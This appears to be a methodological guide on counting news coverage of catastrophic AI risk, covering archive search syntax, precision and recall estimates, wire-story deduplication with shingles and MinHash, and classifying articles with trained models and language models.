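LexisNexis' *How are Multiple Connectors Processed?* confirms that Nexis processes OR first, so every hit has to contain "existential risk", as Nerlich wanted. The total of 2,000 is consistent with this. Paluch found about seven times as many articles containing "artificial intelligence" in just 14 American outlets, so a search that matched every English-language article with that phrase would have returned far more than 2,000.

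In Factiva or ProQuest, the same string would return every article with the phrase "artificial intelligence", including product launches and company results. For this reason, Dow Jones gives "wheat and pesticides or herbicides" as an example of a badly written search, and ProQuest has a similar example in its training material. A researcher who copied Nerlich's string into ProQuest would probably get a much higher total and might conclude that ProQuest had more coverage of existential risk.

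The position of NOT also matters, because databases apply it differently. In ProQuest, `AI OR chatbot NOT film` finds stories that contain "AI" or "chatbot" but excludes any that contain "film". Factiva applies NOT only to "chatbot", so film reviews that contain "AI" stay in the results.

Where the documentation doesn't give the order in which a search tool applies AND and OR, guessing it can lead to mistakes. In the forum post *Why query_string doesn't honor the usual precedence rules?*, a user of the search software Elasticsearch reports a test on three documents. `(A OR B) AND C` returned two of them and `A OR (B AND C)` returned all three, but the version without brackets returned only one, which matched neither reading.

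Brackets solve the problem, since all these archives process the terms inside them first or let users group terms with them. A safe version is:

```
"existential risk" AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence")
```

The capitalization of AND and OR may also need changing when a search moves between archives. Media Cloud requires capitals, while LexisNexis warns users of Lexis+, its legal service, that capitals may produce unexpected results. To interpret an old published search without brackets, a researcher can run both bracketed versions in the original archive and see which one returns the same total as the unbracketed search.

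### How the vocabulary has changed

Nerlich's survey of British newspapers shows how much the language had changed by 2023. The first matching article dates from 2007. "Existential risk" became more familiar from 2012 through the Cambridge centre, whose concerns also included climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology. In 2015 newspapers quoted Elon Musk calling AI our "biggest existential threat" and Hawking on "the end of the human race". Toby Ord's 2020 book brought in "unaligned AI", and an April 2023 *Financial Times* article discussed "God-like AI" and alignment. Nerlich, who studies language and science, knew the word "alignment" only from car tyres before starting the survey.

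A dictionary that contained only "existential risk" would miss the Hawking quotation unless the article used the phrase elsewhere. It could also miss reports of the biggest AI-risk news event of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's statement. The statement uses the phrase "the risk of extinction", so the search would find a report only if it also contained "existential risk". Recall could therefore fall in the same week that coverage jumped.

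Some of the newer terms are hard to search for:

- "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Archives use brackets to group terms, so they may not look for it as written. "Probability of doom" and "p doom" are worth testing too.
- "Loss of control" is a common term in AI policy, but reports of car and plane crashes use it as well. Putting "AI" nearby doesn't fully solve this, because the car may have been driving itself.
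- "Superintelligence" also appears as two words. Nerlich quotes Hawking in 2017 on a "super intelligent AI", and diplomatic news in 2026 used both "super intelligence" and "SI". The abbreviation also stands for the international system of units and for *Sports Illustrated*, so it needs another AI term close by.

Names of organisations cause a different kind of false hit. Since Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, an article about its engineers' pay can match "superintelligence". If the dictionary includes "AI safety", every mention of the Center for AI Safety counts, even in a list of donations. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk can bring in articles about asteroids or pandemics that quote one of its researchers. If the full text is available, a program can delete the names and then check whether the rest still matches. Excluding every story that contains these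 names would lose many relevant stories that quote the same organisations.

Such names affect the trend because each appears at a particular time. A search for "superintelligence" would have lower precision after Meta used the word in its lab's name, and the extra hits could look like growing concern about AI.

Vocabulary can also depend on a writer's opinions. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) gives the example of supporters of same-sex marriage who began to say "marriage equality" instead of "gay marriage". Searching for only one phrase would give a biased picture of the debate. People who worry about AI tend to write "existential risk", while those who ridicule the idea may prefer "doomers" or "apocalyptic fantasies". A dictionary without the sceptics' words would undercount articles that dismiss the danger.

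### Finding terms with a program

People are bad at thinking of search terms, even for subjects they know well. King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, to list words that would find tweets about Obamacare, the American health-care reform. The median list had 8 words, and no two lists were the same. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list.

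The choice of words strongly affected the results. In a similar test on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, King and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the tweets each person's list would find. The public reaction looked extremely negative with some lists and fairly positive with others, because people had included different numbers of words about solidarity.

But people easily recognise a good term when they see one. King and colleagues therefore let a program suggest terms and a person choose among them. For catastrophic AI risk, the method would work like this:

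1. Collect a reference set of stories that are definitely about the subject, for example by searching for "human extinction" and "artificial intelligence" and checking the results.
2. Collect a larger search set that probably contains more relevant stories, such as all other stories about AI.
3. Train several statistical classifiers to tell the two sets apart, and apply them to the search set.
4. Pick out the stories that at least one classifier wrongly assigns to the reference set. These mistakes are useful, because the stories resemble the known examples but don't contain the original search terms.
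5. Find the words that are more common in those stories than in the rest of the search set, and rank them.
6. Choose the good terms, add them to the search, and repeat.

The ranking uses four counts. Let a be the number of look-alike stories that contain a word and b the number of other stories that contain it. Let c and d be the numbers in the same two groups that don't contain it. With the settings King and colleagues use, the score is proportional to

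[a! × b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!] × [c! × d! ÷ (c + d + 1)!]

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! equals 1. Suppose there are four look-alike stories and four others. A word found in all four look-alikes and none of the others scores 1/25. A word found in two of each scores only 1/900, because it does nothing to separate them. A word found only in the other four stories would also score 1/25, so the program puts it in a separate list of terms that suggest a story is irrelevant.

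A person still needs to review the lists. In a test on tweets about the Boston bombing, the program correctly suggested "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim". But its list of words typical of irrelevant tweets included "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname. Using that list for exclusions without reviewing it would have removed relevant tweets.

The method needs the full text of the stories, so it suits TDM Studio or Infini-News better than Media Cloud. It also draws its terms from the reference set, and examples from 2023 will yield the vocabulary of 2023, so a long series needs examples from each period.

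### Estimating precision

To estimate precision, a researcher draws a random sample of hits and applies the coding rule to each. If 120 of 200 pass, the estimate is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67.

The first 200 results are a poor sample for measuring precision, because archives often sort them by relevance. Stories the researcher can't open are another source of error. Allaham and colleagues could collect the text of only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had found through GDELT, or 17.5%. The others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Precision measured on the readable articles may not apply to the rest, especially if the business press is behind a paywall and film reviews are free.

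The sample should also exclude any stories used to write the dictionary. If a researcher reads 200 hits, removes the terms that caused false positives, and then tests the new search on the same 200, precision will look higher than it is.

### Estimating recall

Recall is harder to estimate because the missed stories are among the non-hits, almost all of which are irrelevant. In the hypothetical month, the final search returned 200 stories and missed 30 relevant ones among the 49,800 non-hits. A random sample of 1,000 non-hits would contain 0.6 of the missed stories on average and would have a 55% chance of containing none.

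If the researcher found no relevant stories in the sample of non-hits, recall could still be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. The upper 95% limit for the rate of relevant stories among non-hits would be about 3 in 1,000, or roughly 149 missed stories in the whole month. The researcher would have to read 16,600 non-hits to expect to find even ten missed stories.

A broader search makes this practical. The AI list alone returned 2,500 stories, including the 200 hits. The other 2,300 contain 28 of the 30 missed stories, so about 1 in 82 is relevant instead of 1 in 1,660. If the researcher reads 500 of them and finds six relevant ones, the estimate is about 28 missed stories, and the estimated recall is 120 ÷ (120 + 28), or 0.81. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.92. The estimate also leaves out the two relevant stories that contain no term from the AI list. That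 omission is acceptable if the AI list is broad, but with a short list the recall estimate would be too high.

Another check uses stories the researcher found without the dictionary, for example by reading selected issues of a newspaper. If the search finds 40 out of 50 of these stories, recall on that set is 0.80. A set drawn from reports of famous events would overstate recall, because the best-known stories tend to use the most obvious words.

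### Measuring each period

The following invented example shows how changing vocabulary can distort a series. It applies a dictionary written in 2023 to three different years. The last column is hits × precision ÷ recall, the formula given earlier.

| Year | Hits | Precision | Recall | Estimated relevant stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 140 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 750 |
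| 2026 | 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 800 |

Hits increased tenfold between 2015 and 2023, but coverage grew only about fivefold. Hits overstated the growth because the dictionary missed half of the older stories. From 2023 to 2026, hits rose by 20% and coverage by about 7%. Applying the 2023 figures to every year would not have corrected the overstated growth.

Even the 7% could be due to sampling error. If the researcher reads 200 hits from each of two years and precision is about 0.60 in both, sampling error in precision alone can make the corrected totals differ by around 16%. Error in recall adds to this uncertainty.

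For a ten-year series, reading 200 hits and 500 other AI stories from each year means 7,000 articles, or about 233 hours at two minutes each. Measuring precision every year takes only about 67 of those hours. For recall, the researcher could group years with similar vocabulary, such as 2017 to 2022, 2023 to 2024, and 2025 to 2026, and read 1,000 of the other AI stories from each group. That would take 100 hours instead of 167 and give a firmer estimate for each group, but it would hide any change within a group.

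## Wire stories and other copies

A search can have perfect precision and still return the same text dozens of times, because every copy of a relevant story is also relevant. The usual check of reading a random sample of hits therefore won't show how many are copies.

### How one text becomes many records

Agencies such as AP and Reuters send their stories to clients, who may publish, shorten or rewrite them. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how much a wire story could be edited in the American press, first by agency staff when a member newspaper sent it in, then by local bureaus, and then by newspapers that cut it to fit the page. Syndicates sell columns in a similar way, so one opinion article about AI doom can run in many papers.

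Newspaper chains also share stories among their own titles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) classifies 150 pairs of articles that a program had matched across outlets. It labels 52 pairs as agency copy, 40 as sharing within one media group, 22 as syndicated material, 8 as press releases and one as an aggregator's copy. The other 27 were errors. An AI assistant drafted the labels and two of the authors checked a subset, so the proportions are rough. But a filter that removed only agency stories would have left more than half of the real copies.

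Aggregators such as MSN and Yahoo republish other outlets' articles on their own sites. El Ouadi and Beskow report that GDELT collected 562,012 articles from MSN and 503,882 from Yahoo News in the first half of 2023, which includes the weeks around the extinction statement. Together, these make up about 3% of GDELT's English articles.

An outlet can also duplicate its own work. It may publish an updated version at a new URL, or supply a commercial archive with both the print and web editions of an article. Even an unchanged story can have many URLs. Bhargava's *Tech Brief* lists a dozen that Media Cloud's older system found for one Reuters story, which differed according to whether the link came from the feed for top news, world news or domestic news.

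### What each archive does with copies

Media Cloud leaves Yahoo and Google out of its curated collections and, according to Bermejo and colleagues, excludes content syndicators from its directory. A search of a national collection should therefore return few aggregator copies. Media Cloud identifies stories by their URLs, so an update at the same URL doesn't add to the count, but an update at a new URL or a reprint on another outlet's site can.

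The older system also merged stories that had the same title, outlet and date. Bhargava estimates that address and title matching together identified about 25% of stories as duplicates. Both methods worked only within a single outlet, so the 25% does not include reprints in other outlets.

The old system could also have affected published counts of AI risk coverage in another way. To remove link text, it deleted any sentence that appeared in several of an outlet's stories in the same week, except in the first story. Bhargava admits that this sometimes removed repeated quotations. If a newspaper ran five stories in one week that quoted the extinction statement in an identical sentence, four of them could have lost the words "risk of extinction" and dropped out of the search results.

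GDELT keeps the copies and publishes a separate file of links between similar articles, starting in July 2021. The GDELT Project's *Announcing The Global Similarity Graph* explains that a program compares the nouns in each article's opening text using cosine similarity, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words, regardless of order. The file includes pairs that score as low as 0.3, so anyone looking for copies needs a much higher cut-off. The program compares only articles collected within about half an hour of each other, so an agency story that a newspaper posts the next morning will have no direct link to the original.

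In Factiva, the article count depends on the duplicate filter described earlier. Jinfo's *Factiva deduplication explained* (2008) notes that users could set the filter as a default for all their searches. Two people running the same query could then get different totals without knowing why, so it's worth recording the setting with the query.

LexisNexis has had the opposite problem of omitting agency stories from the newspapers that printed them. Weaver and Bimber searched LexisNexis and Google News for stories about nanotechnology from January 2006 to August 2007. LexisNexis lacked more than half of the stories in major papers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines*. It held the agencies' original stories but not the copies in papers such as the *Chicago Tribune*. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*,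 attribute this to American licensing agreements. They found many Dutch print articles in LexisNexis that relied on agency copy, so the problem doesn't apply everywhere.

After a widely reprinted warning about AI, a Nexis count may therefore show a much smaller peak than a Media Cloud count, even if both cover the same newspapers.

### How much news is copied

Boumans and colleagues compared 247,161 Dutch news articles from 2014 with all 119,452 stories that the national agency, ANP, released that year. They counted an article as based on agency copy if its cosine similarity to an ANP story from the same day or the previous two days was at least 0.65, a level at which most of the content was identical. By this rule, 48.4% of the articles were based on agency copy.

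The average share of agency copy was 68% for online news and 23% for print. It reached 75% for Nu.nl, a news site with no print edition, but was 16% for the print edition of *de Volkskrant*, a quality newspaper. Adding websites to a series that began with print editions would probably add a lot of agency copy.

Boumans and colleagues write that each ANP story that news outlets used led to 1.76 articles on average. That doesn't match their count of 119,555 articles based on 48,884 ANP stories, which is at least 2.4 articles per story.

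Two English-language studies report lower figures, partly because they measure different things. For *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, Nicholls (2019) collected about 162,000 articles that leading American and British news sites published between 13 April and 12 May 2017, along with the output of four agencies. Measured by amount of text rather than number of articles, 27.3% of the content came from agencies, 70.1% was original, and 1.1% was copied from other outlets without an obvious explanation.

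Metales and colleagues had no agency feed to compare with, so they looked for near-copies at other outlets. In a random sample of 200,000 English articles from Common Crawl News, dated 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had one. The true figure must be higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, and an article with exactly one copy had about a 28% chance of having that copy in the sample. For the same reason, a researcher should look for copies before drawing a sample of stories to read.

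The 37,705 articles with near-copies formed 12,243 groups. Keeping one article from each group would remove 25,462 articles, or about 13% of the sample. Most groups involved two outlets, but 165 involved between 11 and 50.

These averages don't measure how much coverage of catastrophic AI risk is copied. The proportion could be much higher in the week of a major announcement, when agencies report it and hundreds of clients need a story quickly. There seems to be no published estimate of how much coverage of the extinction statement was agency copy. Measuring it would require the full text of articles from many outlets in late May and early June 2023.

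### Addresses and exact text

The easiest way to find duplicates is to put every web address into a standard form. A program converts each address to lower case, removes tracking codes and follows redirects. This should reduce the dozen Reuters addresses to one. This method can't find copies on other sites. Removing too much of an address can also merge different stories, since some sites identify an article only by a number after a question mark.

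The next step is to compare hashes, short codes that a program calculates from each article's text. Identical texts have the same hash, so the program can find exact copies among millions of articles by sorting the codes. It should first convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation, because even one extra comma changes the hash.

Hashes fail to match copies of a story once an editor has changed the text of one. The GDELT Project's *GDG* describes an AP story on the *Arizona Daily Star*'s website that underwent 19 edits after publication, including one that changed "signed" to "has signed". Two newspapers' copies of the same AP story could have different hashes just because the archive saved one before an edit and the other after it.

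### Overlapping word sequences

To find edited copies, a program can break each article into overlapping sequences of words, known as shingles. With five-word shingles, the sentence "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity within decades" has five, starting with "experts warn AI could wipe" and "warn AI could wipe out". The program then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two articles:

Jaccard similarity = shingles found in both articles ÷ distinct shingles found in either

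If another newspaper changes "Experts" to "Scientists", the two sentences share four shingles out of six, a similarity of 0.67. Changing "could" to "might" instead leaves only one shared shingle out of nine, or 0.11, because that word appears in four of the five shingles. A single edit matters much less in a full article, and changing one word in the middle of a 500-word story would typically reduce the similarity only to 0.98.

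Cutting a story has a larger effect. If a newspaper prints the first 200 words of a 400-word agency story, the similarity is 196 ÷ 396, or 0.49, even though every word is copied. Metales and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6, but they compared only the first 2,000 characters of each article, so cuts near the end matter less. Another solution is to divide the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter article, which gives 1 here.

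Independent reports that quote the same statement will also share some shingles. The 22-word extinction statement contains 18 five-word shingles. If two independent 500-word reports had only that sentence in common, their similarity would be 18 ÷ 974, or about 0.02, so they would be unlikely to be merged.

Standard text that appears on many pages is a more common cause of errors. Metales and colleagues found 27 false matches, all from material such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the proportion of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but lost 7 real copies. Nicholls found parts of AP's copyright notice in more than 17,000 articles, and recommends ignoring any seven-word sequence that occurs 50 times or more. A larger collection would need a higher limit, because otherwise the program could ignore the text of a very widely reprinted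 story.

Cosine similarity is an alternative, but a suitable threshold depends on the purpose of the comparison. Boumans and colleagues used 0.65 to find articles that relied heavily on an agency. *Automating the Analysis of Public Saliency and Attitudes towards Biodiversity* (2024) used 0.95 to find nearly unchanged reprints and compared articles published up to two months apart.

### MinHash and banding

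Comparing every pair of articles takes too long in a large collection. In an example from the GDELT Project's *Using The GSG Document Embeddings To Visualize Story Clusters Using Gephi*, a search for vaccination news from a single day found 19,598 articles, which form about 192 million pairs. A technique called MinHash replaces each article's shingles with a short list of numbers that is much faster to compare:

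1. Choose, say, 100 hash functions. Each one assigns an effectively random number to every possible shingle.
2. For each function, keep the lowest number that any of the article's shingles receives. This gives the article a signature of 100 numbers.
3. Count the positions at which two articles' signatures have the same number. The proportion is an estimate of their Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because every shingle in the two articles is equally likely to receive the lowest number. The signatures match at a given position if that lowest shingle appears in both articles. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

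The program would still have to compare 192 million pairs of signatures. Banding avoids most of that work by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers and comparing two articles only if they have at least one identical band. If their similarity is s, a single number matches with probability s, and a whole band matches with probability s^r. The probability that none of the b bands match is (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability that the program compares the two articles is

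1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches in any given band with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that none of the 20 bands match is (1 − 0.8^5)^20, or about 0.0004, so the program will almost certainly compare the pair. The table also shows results for the same 100 numbers divided into 25 bands of 4.

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 25 bands of 4 |
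|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | More than 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

For a threshold of 0.6, the first setting would miss a fifth of the pairs that only just qualify. The second would miss 3% of them but compare more unrelated pairs. The extra comparisons take computing time but needn't cause errors, because the program can calculate the actual similarity of each candidate pair and reject any below the threshold.

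Finally, the program joins matching pairs into groups. If article A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C are not very similar. This can put unrelated stories together when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 0.6, this seems to be a minor problem. Metales and colleagues found that 98% of the articles in groups of three or more were direct near-copies of the group's earliest article.

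### Rewritten copies

Shingles can't identify a thoroughly rewritten story. *Rewrite the News* (2026), which traces sentences reused across news agencies, found that they were rarely copied word for word and were often paraphrased or summarised. Metales and colleagues tested their program on 200 articles. It recognised 92% of copies edited the way newspapers usually edit agency stories, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

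Text embeddings are the usual alternative. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two passages can have similar embeddings even if they use different words. The GDELT Project's *Experiments Using Universal Sentence Encoder Embeddings For News Similarity* gives the example of "knife attack" and "stabbing incident".

Reporters who independently cover the same announcement also write articles with similar meanings. Metales and colleagues found that, when measured by embeddings, such reports were nearly as similar to the original as rewritten copies were. A researcher who merges articles with similar embeddings could therefore mistake the *Guardian*'s own report on the extinction statement for a copy of Reuters'.

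Another test measured how many of the names in a later article were missing from the earlier one, on the theory that a reporter working independently would mention new people or places. This separated the language models' rewrites from independent reports very well, but it recognised only 17% of real articles derived from the same source. For now, shingles are the better choice for a published series, with a note that the count of originals includes some rewrites.

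If newspapers increasingly use language models to reword agency stories, the program will find fewer of the copies each year. The number of apparent originals will then rise even if journalists don't write more about AI.

### When only titles and addresses are available

Media Cloud lets researchers download links to the matching stories but not their text, so the simplest way to find copies is to compare titles. A researcher can remove outlet names and punctuation from the titles, then merge stories that have identical titles and appeared within a few days of each other. GDELT's similarity file also links articles with identical titles, because these are typically agency stories, syndicated material or articles shared within a media group.

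Title matching will miss many copies, since newspapers often write their own headlines for agency stories. It can also merge different articles with generic titles such as "Letters to the editor". Web addresses sometimes show that a story came from an agency. Mail Online, for example, put AP stories in a section with "/wires/ap/" in its address.

The GDELT Project's *A Quarter-Billion Global Similarity Graph Document Embeddings Now Available Back to 2020* describes ready-made embeddings for more than 250 million articles since January 2020. These can suggest likely copies even if the original pages have disappeared, but someone then needs to check a sample of the pairs, for the reason given above. If the pages are still online, downloading the text of the hits and comparing shingles is more reliable.

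Another option is to remove every story that credits an agency, but this depends on whether the outlets give credit. Nicholls found that American and British sites usually credited agency copy. In the Dutch study, *De Telegraaf* never did, in print or online.

### Keeping or merging copies

Researchers should count every copy if they want to measure how widely stories about catastrophic AI risk circulated, but count each text only once if they want to measure how much journalists wrote.

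Both series can use the same classified stories. A person or model classifies one article in each group, and a program gives the others the same label. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) describes a similar system, which automatically linked a new article to the same protests as an almost identical article that had already been reviewed. For AI risk, someone should check heavily cut versions, because a newspaper may have removed the paragraph about extinction.

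The researcher should treat copies the same way in the hits and in the total number of stories. If a search returns 200 hits out of 50,000 stories, and 60 of the hits and 5,000 of all stories are surplus copies, removing the copies from both counts leaves 140 hits out of 45,000 stories, or 0.31%. Removing them only from the hits would understate the share at 0.28%.

| Treatment | Calculation | Share |
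|---|---|---|
| Keep copies in both | 200 ÷ 50,000 | 0.40% |
| Merge copies in both | 140 ÷ 45,000 | 0.31% |
| Merge copies among the hits only | 140 ÷ 50,000 | 0.28% |

The third figure mixes two units, with original stories in the numerator and publications in the denominator. It can also create a false trend. If the outlets wrote the same 45,000 original stories the next month but surplus copies on other subjects rose from 5,000 to 15,000, the third figure would fall from 0.28% to 0.23%, while the second would stay at 0.31%.

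Merging copies in the total requires the text of every story, which may be impractical for a ten-year series. A researcher can instead choose several three-day periods in each year, collect everything the outlets published in them, and estimate what proportion were surplus copies. The researcher needs every story from each period because a random sample would separate many copies from their originals. If this is impossible too, it is safer to keep copies in both the hits and the total and describe the result as a measure of circulation.

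Merging copies also creates a problem for a series that averages the shares of separate outlets. If ten newspapers run the same agency story and the researcher keeps only the earliest copy, one paper is credited with the whole story and the other nine with none of it. Giving each paper a tenth of a story avoids this, as long as the papers' totals follow the same rule. The merged story should carry the date of the earliest copy. Keeping the latest copy, an option in LexisNexis' Newsdesk, could move a story from May into June.

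### Copies and separate reports of one event

Merging copies is different from grouping all reports of the same event, which would hide how many newsrooms chose to cover it.

Cai and colleagues grouped articles by event to study coverage of disasters and terrorist attacks. They matched articles to events by type, country and date, then used a language model to check whether each article discussed the event. This linked 27,441 articles to 470 events in the first half of 2020. The median event had 13 English articles and the largest had 2,405. They wanted to explain this difference, which counting each event once would have erased.

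Event counts, such as the OECD's count of AI incidents, show how many things happened. They are harder to apply to catastrophic AI risk because much of the coverage concerns something that has not happened. A warning doesn't have a location as an earthquake does, and an interview in which a scientist repeats a warning from years ago may not belong to any event.

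## Classifying stories with trained models and language models

A search wide enough to find nearly every relevant story also returns film reviews, company news and passing mentions. Researchers can sort the results with a classifier, a model that predicts whether a story belongs to a category, such as stories mainly about catastrophic AI risk. They usually collect candidates with a wide keyword filter first, then run the classifier on each one.

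In the hypothetical month used earlier, the AI list alone returned 2,500 stories, including 148 of the 150 relevant ones. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of the relevant candidates and rejects 98% of the others. It would accept 133 relevant stories and 47 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.89. The strictest dictionary in the earlier table had a similar precision, 0.78, but a recall of only 0.47. The keyword list that selects candidates for the classifier should therefore favour recall, even if most of the stories it returns are irrelevant.

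### From coding rule to classifier

The work has six steps:

1. Write a codebook, which turns the coding rule into instructions with examples of hard cases.
2. Draw a random sample of candidates from every period and have at least two people label them independently, revising the codebook until they agree well.
3. Set some of the labelled stories aside as a test set.
4. Use the rest to train a model, or to write and improve a prompt for a language model.
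5. Run the finished classifier on the test set and calculate its error rates for each period.
6. Score all the candidates with the same model and prompt, and save the scores.

As with a dictionary, the test stories must not be used in step 4. Different newspapers' copies of a Reuters story can easily end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the classifier look better than it is, so all copies of a story should go in the same set.

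Training usually means using labelled examples to adjust a small language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, did this with ModernBERT, an open model, and the articles that readers had labelled for Baker and colleagues' index of economic policy uncertainty. They used half the labels for training and half for checking. The trained model classified 81.5% of the articles correctly, compared with 65.3% for a keyword classifier. In a second test, on whether articles in historical American newspapers discussed politics, the figures were about 92% and 77%.

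This kind of accuracy is less informative when the subject is rare. If 6% of AI stories are about catastrophic risk, a program that rejected every story would be 94% accurate.

A large language model can classify stories from a prompt alone, but including examples in the prompt can greatly improve the results. Ghomi and Hurtado (2025), in *RAUI*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score economic uncertainty in Spanish news for the Bank of Spain. In each prompt they included at least ten headlines, each with the score they would give it. Without these examples, the scores were very noisy, and for some topics practically meaningless.

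For catastrophic AI risk, the prompt could ask separately about each of the four conditions in the coding rule, and then about the story's stance. A researcher who later wants to count passing mentions too could reuse those answers instead of running the model again.

It's best to settle on the model and prompt before anyone sees the chart. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often the choice of model and prompt can lead to a wrong conclusion in a statistical test. At least one combination led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and in 66.5% when the choice was limited to the top models. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the most striking trend may be charting the prompt's errors.

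### The AI-GPR Index

Iacoviello and Tong's AI-GPR Index, from March 2026, is the closest test so far of keywords against a language model on a long news series. It measures geopolitical risk (wars, major terrorist attacks and tensions between states) in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune* from 1960 to 2025. An older index by Caldara and Iacoviello counted articles containing certain word combinations, such as "war" near "threat". Iacoviello and Tong rebuilt that keyword index for the same three newspapers to compare the two methods directly.

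Their filter accepts any article with at least one of 37 terms, including words as common as "crisis", "attack" and "violence".

| Stage | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 8.5 million | 100% |
| Passed the keyword filter | 4.6 million | 54% |
| Scored above 0 | 1.2 million (26% of those that passed) | About 15% |
| Scored above 0.5 | About 0.4 million (9% of those that passed) | About 5% |

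GPT-4o-mini gave each article that passed a score from 0 to 1, based only on what the article stated or strongly implied, as the prompt required. Besides the rule on films, books, anniversaries and obituaries described earlier, the prompt assigns zero to articles about elections, protests and other domestic politics unless these affect relations between countries. The model received the headline and the first 2,000 characters (about 300 words) of text. Iacoviello and Tong set its temperature to zero, which makes the answers vary as little as possible. They then added up each day's scores, divided by the number of articles published, and scaled the result to average 100 over 1985–2019. Scoring the whole collection cost about $450.

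The daily index has a correlation of 0.69 with the keyword version and is smoother. It peaks at 718, compared with 1,200 for the keyword index, and never falls to zero. It is higher than the keyword index in the 1960s and 1970s, probably because journalists then used expressions that are not on the keyword list. A dictionary of today's AI terms would similarly miss expressions used in articles from 2014.

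Iacoviello and Tong also compared both indexes with the stock market. A typical weekly rise in the AI-GPR Index coincided with a stock return 0.13 percentage points lower, versus 0.09 points lower for the keyword index. Random errors in an index weaken its relationship with other variables. The result therefore suggests that the keyword index contains more of these errors, but it doesn't show that the level of either index is right.

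### From 3.3% to 5.1%

The older index flagged 3.3% of articles. Caldara and Iacoviello had found that 21% of the flagged articles were false hits and that 2.6% of the unflagged articles were relevant. Iacoviello and Tong use these rates to correct the total:

3.3% × 0.79 + 96.7% × 0.026 = 5.1%

Articles that the search missed make up 2.5 of the 5.1 percentage points in the corrected share, almost as much as its correct hits. The 2.6% miss rate has this large an effect because it applies to nearly everything the newspapers published. If it were 1.6%, the corrected share would be 4.2%.

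The corrected figure is close to the 5% of articles that the language model scored above 0.5, and Iacoviello and Tong conclude that both methods find a similar core of serious articles. That agreement depends on the cut-off, since counting every score above zero would give 15%. The older error rates also come from ten newspapers between 1985 and 2019, whereas the new index uses three newspapers.

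### How accurate the scores were

Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles themselves, using the same definition and scale as the model.

| | Humans: zero | Humans: above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model: zero | 65.6% | 4.4% |
| Model: above zero | 4.0% | 26.0% |

The humans and the model agreed on 91.6% of the articles. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for correcting a series. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is 26.0 ÷ 30.4, or 0.86. Specificity, the fraction of irrelevant stories that the model rejects, is 65.6 ÷ 69.6, or 0.94.

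All 42 articles that only the model flagged scored 0.2 or 0.4, and nearly three-quarters scored 0.2. The prompt may be partly responsible. It defines 0.0 to 0.2 as no mention of geopolitical risk and 0.2 to 0.4 as minor tensions, so a score of 0.2 can mean either. A prompt for AI risk should give each value one meaning.

Several other checks used samples of similar size:

- **Repeating the run.** At least 98% of articles received the same score when the model read them again. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong.
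- **Using the full text.** The score stayed the same for 86.7% of articles, but the average rose from 0.129 to 0.153. For a count of stories mainly about AI risk, 2,000 characters should usually be enough, because the coding rule looks for the danger in the headline or opening paragraphs. A count of mentions needs the full text.
- **Reading what the filter rejected.** The model gave a positive score to 0.9% of 2,000 articles that had failed the filter. Applied to all 3.9 million rejected articles, that is about 35,000, or 3% of the total number of positive articles.
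- **Changing the model.** With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 26% of the articles above zero, GPT-4o-mini 30%, and both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 33%.

Iacoviello and Tong describe the four models' results as remarkably similar. A constant difference between models disappears when one model scores the whole series and the researcher scales the average to 100. But switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 partway through the series would raise the count by about a quarter, even if the newspapers' coverage stayed the same.

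Human and model scores had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.85 in every decade, so Iacoviello and Tong argue that the errors are too stable to distort the trend much. This evidence is weaker than it seems. If the model scored every article from the 1990s 0.1 too high, the correlation for that decade would stay the same while the index rose. The sample also averages only 150 articles per decade, of which about 45 would be relevant, too few to detect a moderate change in sensitivity.

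### Filtering by meaning

Ghomi and Hurtado replaced the keyword filter with a search based on text embeddings. For each of ten topics, they compared the embedding of a short query, such as "inflation and prices", with those of over four million Spanish articles from 2000 to 2025 and kept the most similar articles, about 130,000 per topic. A three-word query worked much better than a 133-word description of the same topic. GPT-4o-mini then rejected off-topic articles and scored the uncertainty in the rest, for about €40 per topic.

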